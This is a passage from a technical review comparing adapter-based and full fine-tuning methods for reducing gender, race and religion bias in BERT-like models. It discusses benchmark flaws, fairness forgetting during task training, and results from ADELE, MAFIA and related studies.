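On StereoSet, the two methods are practically equal. Each removes about four points of bias, and the gap of 0.39 between them is smaller than the variation between runs. On CrowS-Pairs, the adapter does much better, and only its improvement is statistically significant.

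The adapter's advantage on CrowS-Pairs looks smaller when counted in sentence pairs. Of the 262 gender pairs, the original BERT rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely in 150, the fully fine-tuned model in 147 on average, and the adapter model in about 135. The adapter's results also vary much less between runs. Full fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 2.15 percentage points, so one run could easily score 54% or 58%, and a study with a single seed might find a clear improvement or none.

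Neither method reduces the language modelling score. Xie and Lukasiewicz also measure pseudo-perplexity (lower is better), which reflects how well the model predicts each word of ordinary Wikipedia text when that word is hidden. It falls from 5.17 to 4.93 with the adapter and rises to 5.52 with full fine-tuning. The adapter's improvement may come from its training text, which is also from Wikipedia, rather than from debiasing. Meade and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar improvement in their own experiments.

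Differences between training recipes can matter more than the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning. Meade and colleagues also trained all of BERT Base's weights on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, but their model's StereoSet score fell only to 59.61, compared with 56.43 for Xie and Lukasiewicz. That gap of more than three points is about eight times the difference between the adapter and full fine-tuning in the table. Comparing an adapter from one paper with a fully fine-tuned model from another would therefore be weak evidence about either method.

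Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, repeat the comparison with text closer to the tasks they study later, using short biographies for gender. The adapter again scores better on CrowS-Pairs, with 53.82 against 54.96 for full fine-tuning. On StereoSet, the adapter lowers the score from 60.03 to 57.10, while full fine-tuning gives 60.28. Each figure is reported without a measure of variation, so the one-point gap on CrowS-Pairs is weak evidence. Still, the adapter does at least as well as full fine-tuning on both benchmarks in both studies.

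### Weaker results for race and religion

The adapter's advantage does not carry over to race and religion, even though Xie and Lukasiewicz use much larger adapters for them.

| BERT Base | Race, CrowS-Pairs | Race, StereoSet | Religion, CrowS-Pairs | Religion, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.33 | 57.03 | 62.86 | 59.70 |
| Full fine-tuning for debiasing | 57.65 ± 3.61 | 57.67 ± 0.70 | 65.33 ± 2.73 | 60.76 ± 1.38 |
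| Debiasing adapter | 57.20 ± 4.16 | 59.10 ± 0.45 | 68.00 ± 4.33 | 58.93 ± 1.19 |

For race, both methods significantly reduce the CrowS-Pairs score, but neither reduces the StereoSet score, and the adapter increases it by two points. For religion, neither method significantly improves the score on either benchmark. The adapter's CrowS-Pairs score for religion worsens by five points, but that part of the benchmark has only 105 pairs, so the change amounts to about five pairs.

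Xie and Lukasiewicz blame these failures on their short, ambiguous word lists, and two of their results support this. Full fine-tuning on the same text fails similarly, which suggests that the adapter's limited size is not the problem. Self-Debias, a method that needs no swap list, does better. It gives the model a description of the bias, identifies the words that this makes more likely, and lowers their probability in the final output. For race, it scores 56.70 on CrowS-Pairs and 54.30 on StereoSet; for religion, it scores 56.19 and 57.26. However, Meade and colleagues note that Self-Debias doesn't change the model's internal vectors, so it can't debias a model later trained for natural language inference or sentence similarity.

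The race experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which trains on posts from a hate speech collection, shows that a lower CrowS-Pairs score is not always better. Full fine-tuning lowers the score from 62.33 to 45.63, and the adapter lowers it to 55.15. Full fine-tuning ends slightly nearer to 50, at a distance of 4.37 points against 5.15, but it overshoots, and the model now prefers the sentence that goes against the stereotype more often than the stereotypical one. The race part has 516 pairs, so the difference in distance amounts to about four pairs.

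They also list one learning rate, 0.00001, for all their debiasing runs. Xie and Lukasiewicz searched for a learning rate for gender adapters and chose one fifty times as high, so the adapter here may have had too little training. It raises the StereoSet race score from 57.06 to 58.56, an increase similar to the one Xie and Lukasiewicz found. In each study, the same adapter therefore reduces racial bias on one benchmark and increases it on the other.

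### A better score from a worse language model

*MAFIA* uses longer, partly machine-generated word lists and gets lower stereotype scores for all three kinds of bias. But its adapters also make BERT worse at recognising sensible completions.

| Adapter for BERT Base in *MAFIA* | StereoSet, before and after | CrowS-Pairs, before and after | Language modelling score, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
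|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.28 → 57.14 | 57.25 → 52.05 | 84.17 → 70.36 | 66.9 → 60.3 |
| Race | 57.03 → 51.87 | 62.33 → 58.92 | 84.17 → 80.23 | 72.3 → 77.2 |
| Religion | 59.71 → 55.31 | 62.86 → 60.00 | 84.17 → 79.41 | 67.8 → 71.0 |

The combined scores, which can be calculated from the published figures, rise for race and religion because the drop in bias outweighs the loss in language modelling. This fits the view that short word lists limited the earlier adapters, even though *MAFIA*'s own lists contain many faulty pairs. For gender, the loss in language modelling is so large that the adapter lowers BERT's combined score. A stereotype score that moves towards 50 is poor evidence of debiasing if the model also gets much worse at rejecting nonsense.

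The adapters of Xie and Lukasiewicz slightly improved the language modelling score, so the word list is a more likely cause of the loss than the use of adapters. When *MAFIA* trained a gender adapter with the pairs from Lauscher and colleagues, the language modelling score fell only to 82.91, but the stereotype scores were higher, at 59.61 on StereoSet and 53.81 on CrowS-Pairs. *MAFIA* also reports a score of exactly 70.36 for a gender adapter in a different model, XLM-R, so one of the two identical scores may be a copying error.

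The improvement also depends on how biased the base model is. On RoBERTa, *MAFIA*'s gender adapter lowers the StereoSet score from 55.51 to 54.60. XLM-R starts close to the ideal score of 50 and barely changes, from 50.36 to 50.27. Its CrowS-Pairs score stays at 56.10, so a model can score almost perfectly on one benchmark and still show bias on the other.

### Effects in other languages

A multilingual model uses the same layers for all its languages, so an adapter trained on English text also changes how the model processes German. To test whether the debiasing carries over, Lauscher and colleagues train ADELE in multilingual BERT on English text only, then run BEC-Pro in both languages. The average bias falls from 0.81 to 0.30 in English (63%) and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German (39%). Reducing bias in German without German training text is useful because swapping gendered words is much harder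 in languages with grammatical gender, where articles and adjectives may have to change too.

WEAT results are less consistent for German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish. Lauscher and colleagues calculate WEAT in two ways for each language, with and without the vectors that enter the first layer. The effect moves closer to zero in eight of the twelve cases and further away in four. The largest improvement is in Italian, where an effect of 1.02 becomes −0.25. In Spanish, the bias grows slightly both times, although the original effects were not significant. The adapter clearly affects other languages, but an improvement in English doesn't guarantee an improvement in them.

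In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare adapters with full fine-tuning. They train on swapped Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, then apply a multilingual version of Self-Debias. They test the models on machine translations of CrowS-Pairs and report each score's distance from 50, so lower is better. The table shows averages over the four languages other than English.

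| Model and bias | Original | Full fine-tuning for debiasing, with Self-Debias | Debiasing adapter, with Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, gender | 4.71 | 2.66 | 3.85 |
| Multilingual BERT, race | 7.02 | 5.32 | 7.44 |
| Multilingual BERT, religion | 16.08 | 14.18 | 15.24 |
| XLM-R, gender | 6.96 | 2.49 | 2.02 |
| XLM-R, race | 7.84 | 12.43 | 7.42 |
| XLM-R, religion | 15.64 | 5.19 | 7.68 |

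Full fine-tuning gives scores closer to 50 than the adapter does in four of the six comparisons, including all three for multilingual BERT. The adapter's scores are closer for gender and race in XLM-R. Results vary widely between languages. In multilingual BERT, the adapter brings the gender score for Chinese to exactly 50 but moves the German score further away, increasing its distance from 50 from 8.48 to 11.88.

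The adapter's English advantage on gender therefore does not appear consistently here, but the experiment is inconclusive because Liang and colleagues used only one random seed and Self-Debias contributes an unknown share of each result. In their second test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences with male and female words, adapters and similar methods do better than full fine-tuning in most languages. The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer from English, because the training text covers every language tested.

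### What the scores can show

The most serious criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is that many of their test sentences are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined a sample of 100 tests from each benchmark. They estimated that only 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence pairs and 3% of CrowS-Pairs were free of the flaws they had identified. Ignoring basic errors, such as spelling mistakes, raises these figures only to 10% and 7%.

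Many of the pairs don't test a stereotype. One pair in CrowS-Pairs compares a Scottish horse with an American one. Another compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence using "rich". A competent model should give a higher probability to "poor" because the "rich" version makes no sense, but the benchmark counts this as bias. An adapter that made the two equally likely would improve the stereotype score by damaging the model's understanding. StereoSet often uses nationalities to test for racial bias. It also misses some real stereotypes because it varies the description and not the group. For example, comparing "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean" cannot show whether the model associates caring more with mothers than with fathers.

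Blodgett and colleagues also question the target of 50. Neither benchmark gives a reason why an unbiased model should prefer the stereotype exactly half the time, and neither has pairs selected to make this true. Both weight every pair equally, however harmful or trivial the stereotype.

Flawed pairs make a small advantage hard to interpret, although they do not obviously favour adapters over full fine-tuning, since both methods are tested on the same sentences. If the estimate of 3% holds for the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, about eight of its 262 pairs are free of flaws. The adapter of Xie and Lukasiewicz changed the result by about 15 pairs, so even if all eight were among them, the other seven or so would be flawed.

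Intrinsic tests also give conflicting results. When Meade and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights on gender-swapped text, bias fell slightly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but the average effect size on a version of WEAT that uses whole sentences rose from 0.62 to 0.72. ADELE's results on BEC-Pro and WEAT conflict in a similar way. Meade and colleagues warn that such benchmarks can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased, because it may have stereotypes that the test doesn't cover. Agreement between several tests, with no loss in language modelling, is much stronger evidence of debiasing than one score near 50. Adapters come reasonably close to that standard for BERT Base and binary gender, but not for race or religion.

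*Debiasing isn't enough!* found weak correlations between masked language models' StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores and how fairly the models behaved on downstream tasks. It tested 28 models: seven originals and three debiased versions of each, one of which was trained on gender-swapped text. The paper recommends against using such intrinsic scores alone to decide whether to deploy a model. None of its models used adapters, though, so the result does not show what happens when the debiasing weights stay frozen.

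Other studies suggest that the choice of words and texts explains part of the mismatch. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* studied older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated that analysis but took the words for WEAT from the task tests. WEAT scores then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none with bias in hate speech detection. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on that task, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly.

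*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the correlation between intrinsic bias and task bias can depend on the text used to measure intrinsic bias. One intrinsic measure had correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations when researchers calculated both from the same biographies. When the intrinsic measure was calculated from different text, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias. Studies of debiasing adapters usually calculate their intrinsic scores from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs or templates rather than from the text of the task.

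## Task training that also updates the base model

Task training updates the base model in set-ups B and C, but only C freezes the debiasing adapter. Lauscher and colleagues tested B with ADELE, and Agarwal and colleagues tested C. In both set-ups, bias fell clearly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### Four measures of downstream bias

Bias-STS-B is the similarity test that compares "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking". The model first trains on STS-B, which has 5,749 sentence pairs with human ratings from 0 to 5. Lauscher and colleagues average the absolute difference between the model's two similarity ratings over 16,980 items, so 0 is ideal. Webster and colleagues instead calculate how closely the difference follows the share of women in each profession. The two scores can disagree, because a model that rated the "man" sentence about 0.3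 higher for every profession would have a gap of 0.3 but no stereotypes about particular jobs.

Bias-NLI uses natural language inference. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, fill a simple template with occupations, gendered words and everyday activities, so that the correct answer is always "neutral". One of their models, which used older word vectors, read "The driver owns a cabinet" and then judged two further sentences:

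| Second sentence | Implied | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

The net neutral score is the average probability of "neutral", here (0.238 + 0.306)/2 = 0.272. The fraction neutral score is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer, here 0. Both scores should be 1.

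Neither score compares men with women directly. A model that called every pair a contradiction would score 0 on fraction neutral, even though gender made no difference to its answers. The scores also depend heavily on the training data. Dev and colleagues trained BERT Base on one inference dataset, SNLI, and got a fraction neutral of 0.397. Lauscher and colleagues trained it on another, MNLI, and got 0.010, though they also put the gendered word in the first sentence instead of the second. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

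The true-positive-rate gap comes from *Bias in Bios* (2019), in which a model reads an online biography and predicts the person's occupation. For each occupation, the gap is the share of women the model classifies correctly minus the share of men. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the model recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. The gap is −20 points. The model finds 120 women and 640 men, so women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 16% of those it recognises. An employer who used it to search for surgeons would make the existing imbalance worse. *What's in a Name?* (2019) combines the gaps for all occupations C into one score:

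√[(1/|C|) × Σ gap²].

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight.

The false-positive-rate difference is for hate speech detection, where a model may flag a harmless sentence such as "I am a Muslim". *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* calculates it on 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups:

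Σ over group terms z of |FPR(z) − FPR(overall)|,

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the model flags. If it flags 5% of harmless sentences overall but 12% of those containing "Muslim", that term adds 7 points. The same measure on real posts is noisier because there are fewer examples.

### ADELE after ordinary fine-tuning

Lauscher and colleagues trained all the weights of each model on STS-B and, separately, on MNLI. The table includes the two larger Zari models.

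| Model | Similarity gap | STS-B, correlation with human ratings | Fraction neutral | Net neutral | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.313 | 88.78 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 84.77 |
| BERT Base with ADELE | 0.121 | 88.93 | 0.127 | 0.173 | 84.13 |
| Zari, swapped text | 0.087 | 89.37 | 0.120 | 0.163 | 85.52 |
| Zari, dropout | 0.118 | 88.22 | 0.106 | 0.115 | 86.06 |

On sentence similarity, ADELE removes 61% of the gap without reducing task performance. On inference, the fraction of test pairs that the model correctly labels neutral rises from 0.010 to 0.127, but the model is still wrong on about 1.69 million of the 1.94 million pairs. Accuracy on ordinary inference examples falls by 0.64 points.

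MNLI has 392,702 training examples, nearly 70 times as many as STS-B. To test whether the amount of task training explained the weaker result, Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without ADELE on MNLI samples of 10,000 to 200,000 examples, with five runs for each size. The results are the main evidence for fairness forgetting. After 10,000 examples, the ADELE model was still much fairer than BERT. By 25,000, it had lost much of that advantage, though it kept a small one at the larger sizes.

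The net neutral score varied widely between runs, both with and without ADELE. This surprised the researchers because the test has almost two million pairs, but the pairs are very repetitive. The test combines 164 occupations with six gendered words, and each of the 984 combinations appears with 1,968 different activities. If a training run slightly changes how the model relates "man" to "physician", thousands of answers can change together. The table includes no measure of this variation, so the improvement from 0.010 to 0.127 is less certain than the size of the test suggests.

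### How task training undoes debiasing

Task training adjusts each weight to reduce the task loss, and this loss has no term for fairness. If θ stands for all the weights being trained, L for the task loss and η for the learning rate, one update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

For any bias measure b(θ), a small update changes the bias by approximately

−η ∇b(θ) · ∇L(θ).

If relying on a stereotype reduces the task loss, the product of the two gradients is negative and the bias grows. This is likely with biographies, because gender helps predict occupation in the training data. If the stereotype neither helps nor hurts, the product is close to zero on average, but individual updates can still disturb the debiasing, and the loss has no term that restores it.

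A debiasing adapter is particularly easy to disturb because the base model still contains its original associations. For example, if a stereotype adds 4 units to some internal signal and the adapter subtracts 4, task training that weakens the adapter's correction to 3 brings back one unit of bias. This can happen even if the task data contain no stereotypes, because the model doesn't have to relearn the association.

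This may explain how so little task training can have such a large effect. Training on 25,000 examples in batches of 32, with two to four passes through the data, takes roughly 1,600 to 3,100 updates, whereas ADELE's debiasing took about 13 million. The learning rates were similar, at 0.00002 for the task and 0.00003 for debiasing. Training on STS-B takes only about 360 to 720 updates, which fits with the better result on sentence similarity.

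*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* offers some evidence about when debiasing is more stable. The researchers measured how much a hate speech model's prediction changed when they removed a group term such as "Muslim", and how sensitive this amount was to small changes in the weights. Both values were lower in their debiased model and stayed low throughout later task training. They suggest that debiasing lasts if the first round of training finds weights that satisfy both the task and fairness objectives. If the two objectives still conflict, removing the fairness objective lets later task training undo the compromise. Masked language modelling on swapped text never uses the task loss, so there is no particular reason to expect an adapter trained this way to reach weights that suit both.

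### Freezing only the adapter

To try to prevent forgetting, Agarwal and colleagues froze the debiasing adapters they had trained on swapped biographies and hate speech posts, then trained BERT on the task for ten epochs. They also tested prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors that go in with the input text, and froze those vectors too. The table shows results for models debiased on the same dataset as the task.

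| Debiasing before the task | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gender gap | Hate speech, F1 | Hate speech, false-positive-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.29 | 13.05 | 68.76 | 1.01 |
| Full fine-tuning for debiasing | 81.27 | 12.86 | 62.48 | 1.07 |
| Adapter, then frozen | 81.28 | 13.22 | 67.39 | 0.78 |
| Prompt tuning, then frozen | 81.10 | 11.98 | 67.15 | 0.54 |

(F1 is an accuracy measure that combines the share of hateful posts the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.)

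The frozen adapter slightly increases the gender gap on biographies. On hate speech, it reduces the false-positive-rate difference by 23% but lowers F1 by 1.4 points. Prompt tuning does better on both tasks, reducing the gender gap by 8% and the false-positive-rate difference by 47%. On the template sentences for hate speech, however, the difference is only 0.01 without debiasing, 0.02 with the adapter and 0.01 with prompt tuning.

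The researchers also applied the debiasing weights to tasks they had not been trained on. After MNLI training, the fraction of neutral predictions was 0.02 with the adapter trained on the biographies, the same as without debiasing, and 0.21 with prompt tuning. On a second, larger hate speech dataset, the difference was 0.34 without debiasing, 0.33 with the adapter and 0.34 with prompt tuning.

Agarwal and colleagues report that their methods in general gave "a significant improvement" in downstream bias on the original datasets. For the adapter, this holds for hate speech but not for biographies. LoRA, another method that adds a small number of weights, also increased the biography gap, to 13.67. The paper gives one value per method, with no significance test or measure of variation between runs. The net neutral score varied so much in the ADELE experiments that a single score of 0.21 on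 a similar test justifies little more than trying prompt tuning again.

They also report that methods with better intrinsic scores tended to have less downstream bias. Prompt tuning fits this pattern, but sparse fine-tuning, which updates only a selected subset of the weights, does not. It had the worst CrowS-Pairs score for gender of the five debiased models but the second-smallest gap on biographies, at 12.04.

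A frozen adapter offers no guarantee because it always applies the same function, but to signals that task training keeps changing. Consider two sentences that differ only in gender. Write Δr for the difference between them in the signal from the base model and Δc for the difference in the adapter's correction. The layer passes on

Δr + Δc.

Debiasing trains the adapter to cancel the unwanted part of Δr. For example, it might learn Δc = −4 when Δr = 4. If task training then raises Δr to 6, the same correction leaves a difference of 2. If it lowers Δr to 3, the correction overshoots and leaves −1. Task training can also change the correction, because the adapter's input comes from the base model.

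The layers after the adapter can also create new bias. A debiased model can still distinguish a biography that uses "she" from one that uses "he". If most nurses in the task data are women, the new output layer can learn to use that distinction, even if none of the debiasing weights change.

The two studies can't show whether freezing the adapter is better than training it. ADELE's unfrozen adapter reached a fraction neutral of 0.127 on natural language inference, compared with 0.02 for the frozen adapter, but it had far more debiasing training. Agarwal and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates on a much narrower type of text. A proper test would use the same debiasing adapter in both set-ups, with several runs of each.

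### Whether debiasing beforehand reaches the task

The adapter results are part of a wider dispute about whether debiasing a model helps when someone else later trains it for a task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* is the main evidence that it does. The researchers trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group terms. They then replaced the output layer and trained all the weights on new data without the penalty. As a control, they ran both stages without the penalty. The table shows the false-positive-rate difference on template sentences. The data come from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

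| First and second training data | Second stage only | Both stages, no debiasing | Both stages, debiasing in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.50 ± 2.8 | 17.67 ± 2.1 | 10.02 ± 1.1 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.01 ± 5.7 | 14.00 ± 0.8 | 12.23 ± 3.3 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.51 ± 5.1 | 8.26 ± 2.5 | 6.86 ± 1.1 |

Debiasing clearly helps when both stages use similar posts, but when the data change, most of the improvement comes from the extra training. For Stormfront followed by Gab, bias falls by 7.78 points with debiasing and 6.01 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In another experiment, the first task was predicting occupations and the second was working out whom a pronoun refers to. Debiasing in the first stage reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 10.54 points to 9.27, but the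 gap was only 8.04 points without that stage.

This is also a more favourable test than the one adapters face, because the first stage already trained the model on a related task.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reach the opposite conclusion. They reduced gender bias in RoBERTa by removing an estimated gender direction from its word vectors, then fine-tuned the model on more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns deleted. Intrinsic bias fell, but the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A model with random initial weights, which could not have absorbed stereotypes from pretraining, ended up with almost the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce it.

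A statistical analysis by Steed and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while differences in the model's intrinsic bias had almost no effect. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation also barely changed the result. They suggest that the surrounding text still differs between men and women when the numbers are equal.

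Another of their experiments shows bias passing from pretraining to the task. They trained models to detect toxic comments after removing every comment that mentioned particular groups. RoBERTa still flagged harmless uses of terms such as "gay", and its pattern of errors across groups correlated at 0.93 with its pattern when trained on all the comments. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. RoBERTa must have learned these associations before task training, since the task data no longer mentioned the groups.

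The two sides are therefore less opposed than they seem. Stereotypes from pretraining can survive when the task data contain little about a group, so debiasing the model beforehand should help in those cases. When the task labels follow a stereotype, the model can learn it from them. Results from Webster and colleagues fit this explanation, and they come from a single debiased model, so differences between debiasing methods can't account for them. Pretraining BERT Large on swapped text reduced the correlation between its similarity ratings and the gender balance of professions from 0.56 to 0.06. On biographies, the slope relating the true-positive-rate gap to an occupation's gender balance did not fall (it was 0.29 before and 0.32 after). STS-B, the similarity dataset, is small and has little to do with occupations, whereas the biography task consists of predicting them. However, the correlation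 of 0.06 has a standard deviation of 0.21 over five runs, so even the improvement on similarity was unreliable.

Further training can also add bias even when there is no labelled task. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) continue BERT's masked language modelling on template sentences about different groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on less common groups. Their method sorts sentences into groups automatically and concentrates on the largest losses within them. The original BERT scores about 60 on StereoSet. With text covering six types of bias, ordinary training made the model more biased, raising the score to 63.93, while their method lowered it to 56.46. With text covering only gender, race and religion, the scores were 59.15 and 52.25 respectively. These results suggest that both the training text and the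 loss affect bias. But the experiments update the whole model and use only intrinsic tests, so they don't show whether the improvement would last through later training on inference or biographies.

*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) is the most direct study of forgetting. Liu, Afshari and colleagues debiased BERT with gender-swapped text. The model's StereoSet score then rose from 53.20 to 54.53 after training on STS-B, 54.94 after an inference task and 54.78 after a biography task. Bias generally increased with the amount of task data. They conclude that the debiased model's score is an approximate lower limit for the task model's score, because fine-tuning on realistic data tends to add bias.

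These increases are small, and the scores stay well below the original BERT's. On downstream tasks, though, the debiased model's advantage over the original is much smaller. In this table, lower bias scores are better.

| BERT Base | Inference, accuracy and bias | Similarity, accuracy and bias | Biographies, accuracy and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task training | 0.795, 0.021 | 0.507, 0.197 | 0.722, 0.018 |
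| Debiased, then ordinary task training | 0.751, 0.020 | 0.473, 0.184 | 0.668, 0.013 |
| Debiased, then task training with a penalty | 0.747, 0.012 | 0.460, 0.169 | 0.661, 0.003 |

Debiasing followed by ordinary task training hardly reduces bias on the inference and similarity tasks, and it lowers accuracy by three to five points on all three tasks. A model can keep most of its intrinsic improvement and still behave much as before on the task. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to debiasing for as long as 150 epochs, which damaged the model's language ability. With 25 epochs, accuracy on biographies was 0.708, but the bias score was 0.015 instead of 0.013.

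The penalty in the last row is a compromise between freezing weights and letting them change freely. Liu and colleagues identify the attention heads (parallel units within each layer's attention mechanism) whose bias fell during debiasing. They then add a term to the task loss that grows as those heads' weights move away from their debiased values. Bias falls further on all three tasks, with a small additional loss of accuracy.

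Restricting the weights less selectively has worked less well. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* found that a general penalty on changes to the debiased model made little difference to bias or increased it. Freezing the whole model except the output layer reduced bias in one of three experiments and increased it in the other two. It also lowered task performance by about 5 to 9 points in all three. The researchers suspect that a model that can adapt so little relies on simple cues, such as treating the mention of a group as a sign of hate speech. Adding a new task adapter gives a frozen model more capacity to learn, and Lauscher and colleagues did this in ADELE to try to prevent forgetting.

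## Task training with the base model frozen

In their last experiment with ADELE, Lauscher and colleagues tried to prevent fairness forgetting by freezing both BERT and the debiasing adapter. They added a new task adapter to each layer and trained it on natural language inference (set-up D). The result was much better than any they got by training all the weights, but they did not run the control experiment that would show how much the debiasing adapter contributed.

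### Stacking the two adapters

In each layer, the signal passes through the frozen part of BERT, then the debiasing adapter, then the task adapter. If v is the signal entering the layer, the layer computes

T(A(B(v))),

where B is the original BERT layer, A is the debiasing adapter and T is the task adapter. Task training changes only T and the output layer. Removing the task adapters restores the debiased language model exactly, so one debiased model can serve several tasks.

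Freezing A does not completely preserve its effect. In the first layer, v comes straight from BERT's unchanged input vectors, so the debiasing adapter receives the same inputs as during its training. From the second layer on, v has passed through at least one task adapter, so the debiasing adapters apply their old corrections to somewhat different inputs. This also happens in set-up C, although here the base weights stay the same.

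### ADELE with a task adapter

The table compares the frozen set-up with the two earlier results on MNLI. Both neutral scores should ideally be 1.

| Set-up | Fraction neutral | Net neutral | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: BERT, all weights trained | 0.010 | 0.082 | 84.77 |
| B: BERT with ADELE, all weights trained | 0.127 | 0.173 | 84.13 |
| D: BERT with ADELE, only a task adapter trained | 0.557 | 0.504 | 81.30 |

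Of the 1.94 million test pairs, the model correctly labels about 250,000 as neutral in B and 1.08 million in D, where it still gets about 860,000 wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary inference examples is 2.8 points lower in D than in B, which Lauscher and colleagues consider tolerable.

They conclude that the frozen set-up retains most of ADELE's debiasing effect. The figures do not quite show this, because the inference test only works on a model already trained on the task, so there is no earlier score to compare with 0.557. The table also doesn't report variation between runs, and the net neutral score varied widely in their other experiments.

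*MAFIA* overlooks this experiment when it contrasts its own adapter-only training with the ADELE work. A footnote in the ADELE paper names the experiment as the one exception to full fine-tuning.

### The missing control

The published table has no row for set-up E (ordinary BERT with a task adapter and no debiasing adapter), so the improvement over A may come partly from training fewer weights.

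The neutral scores are easy to raise without reducing bias. A model that learned nothing about inference and gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have a net neutral score of 0.333, four times BERT's. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 1 on both bias measures but would get only about a third of ordinary examples right.

Uncertainty alone can't explain ADELE's result, since 0.504 is well above one third. The model must favour "neutral" on these pairs, but the reason may have nothing to do with gender. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, list several superficial features that help models guess the labels in inference data, including the number of words the two sentences share. The two sentences in each bias-test pair differ in a single word, such as "woman"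 and "physician". A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication will fail on many such pairs, whatever genders and occupations they mention. If a small task adapter learns this shortcut less thoroughly than full fine-tuning does, its neutral scores will rise without any change in gender bias. A less flexible model could also rely more on shortcuts, which would lower them.

The lower accuracy is consistent with a weaker classifier. *AdapterBias* (2022) reports that BERT Large, without any debiasing, scores 85.3 on MNLI with ordinary adapters and 86.7 with full fine-tuning, a difference of 1.4 points. ADELE with a task adapter loses 3.5 points relative to fully fine-tuned BERT. The comparison is rough because the models and adapters differ, but it suggests that either the task adapter could have been trained better or the debiasing adapter made the task harder to learn.

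Other studies have compared set-ups A and E on different tasks, and their results differ on which is fairer. In the pronoun experiment by Xie and Lukasiewicz, BERT with an adapter had a gap of 0.51 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, much smaller than with full fine-tuning. For GPT-2, the adapter model was slightly more biased. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (2024) found a strong decrease in fairness on biographies when BERT was trained on the task through adapters. On religion in a hate speech dataset, fairness fell by 3.6% for the larger RoBERTa with adapters. It improved in other cases, such as race for the smaller RoBERTa.

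Training fewer weights can therefore reduce or increase bias, depending on the model and the task. If E is more biased than A on MNLI, the debiasing adapter contributes even more than the table suggests. Running E would settle this and requires only one more task adapter, with no debiasing. It would also help to report how often each model wrongly answers "neutral" on ordinary examples and how much its answer changes when "woman" replaces "man".

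### *MAFIA*'s test on sentence similarity

*MAFIA* does include the control. It describes its baseline for toxicity classification as the ordinary language model with a task adapter, and says the architectures are the same as in its sentence similarity experiment. Its results therefore compare E with D, which isolates the effect of adding a debiasing adapter.

The task is STS-B, with its similarity ratings from 0 to 5. *MAFIA* extends the bias test from two genders to seven gender identities, and adds tests with ten ethnic groups and eleven religious terms. In one example, the model compares "A child is playing on the ground" with versions that mention an African-American kid, an Indian kid and so on. If the k versions get the scores s₁ to sₖ, the gap is the average difference over all pairs of versions:

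Δ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j.

The next table gives the results for BERT with one debiasing adapter at a time. The last column is the standard deviation of the model's ratings over 1,000 ordinary STS-B examples, calculated from the published variance. *MAFIA* does not give this variance for the profession adapter.

| Frozen debiasing adapter | Correlation with human ratings | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Standard deviation of ratings |
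|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Religion | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Profession | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | – |

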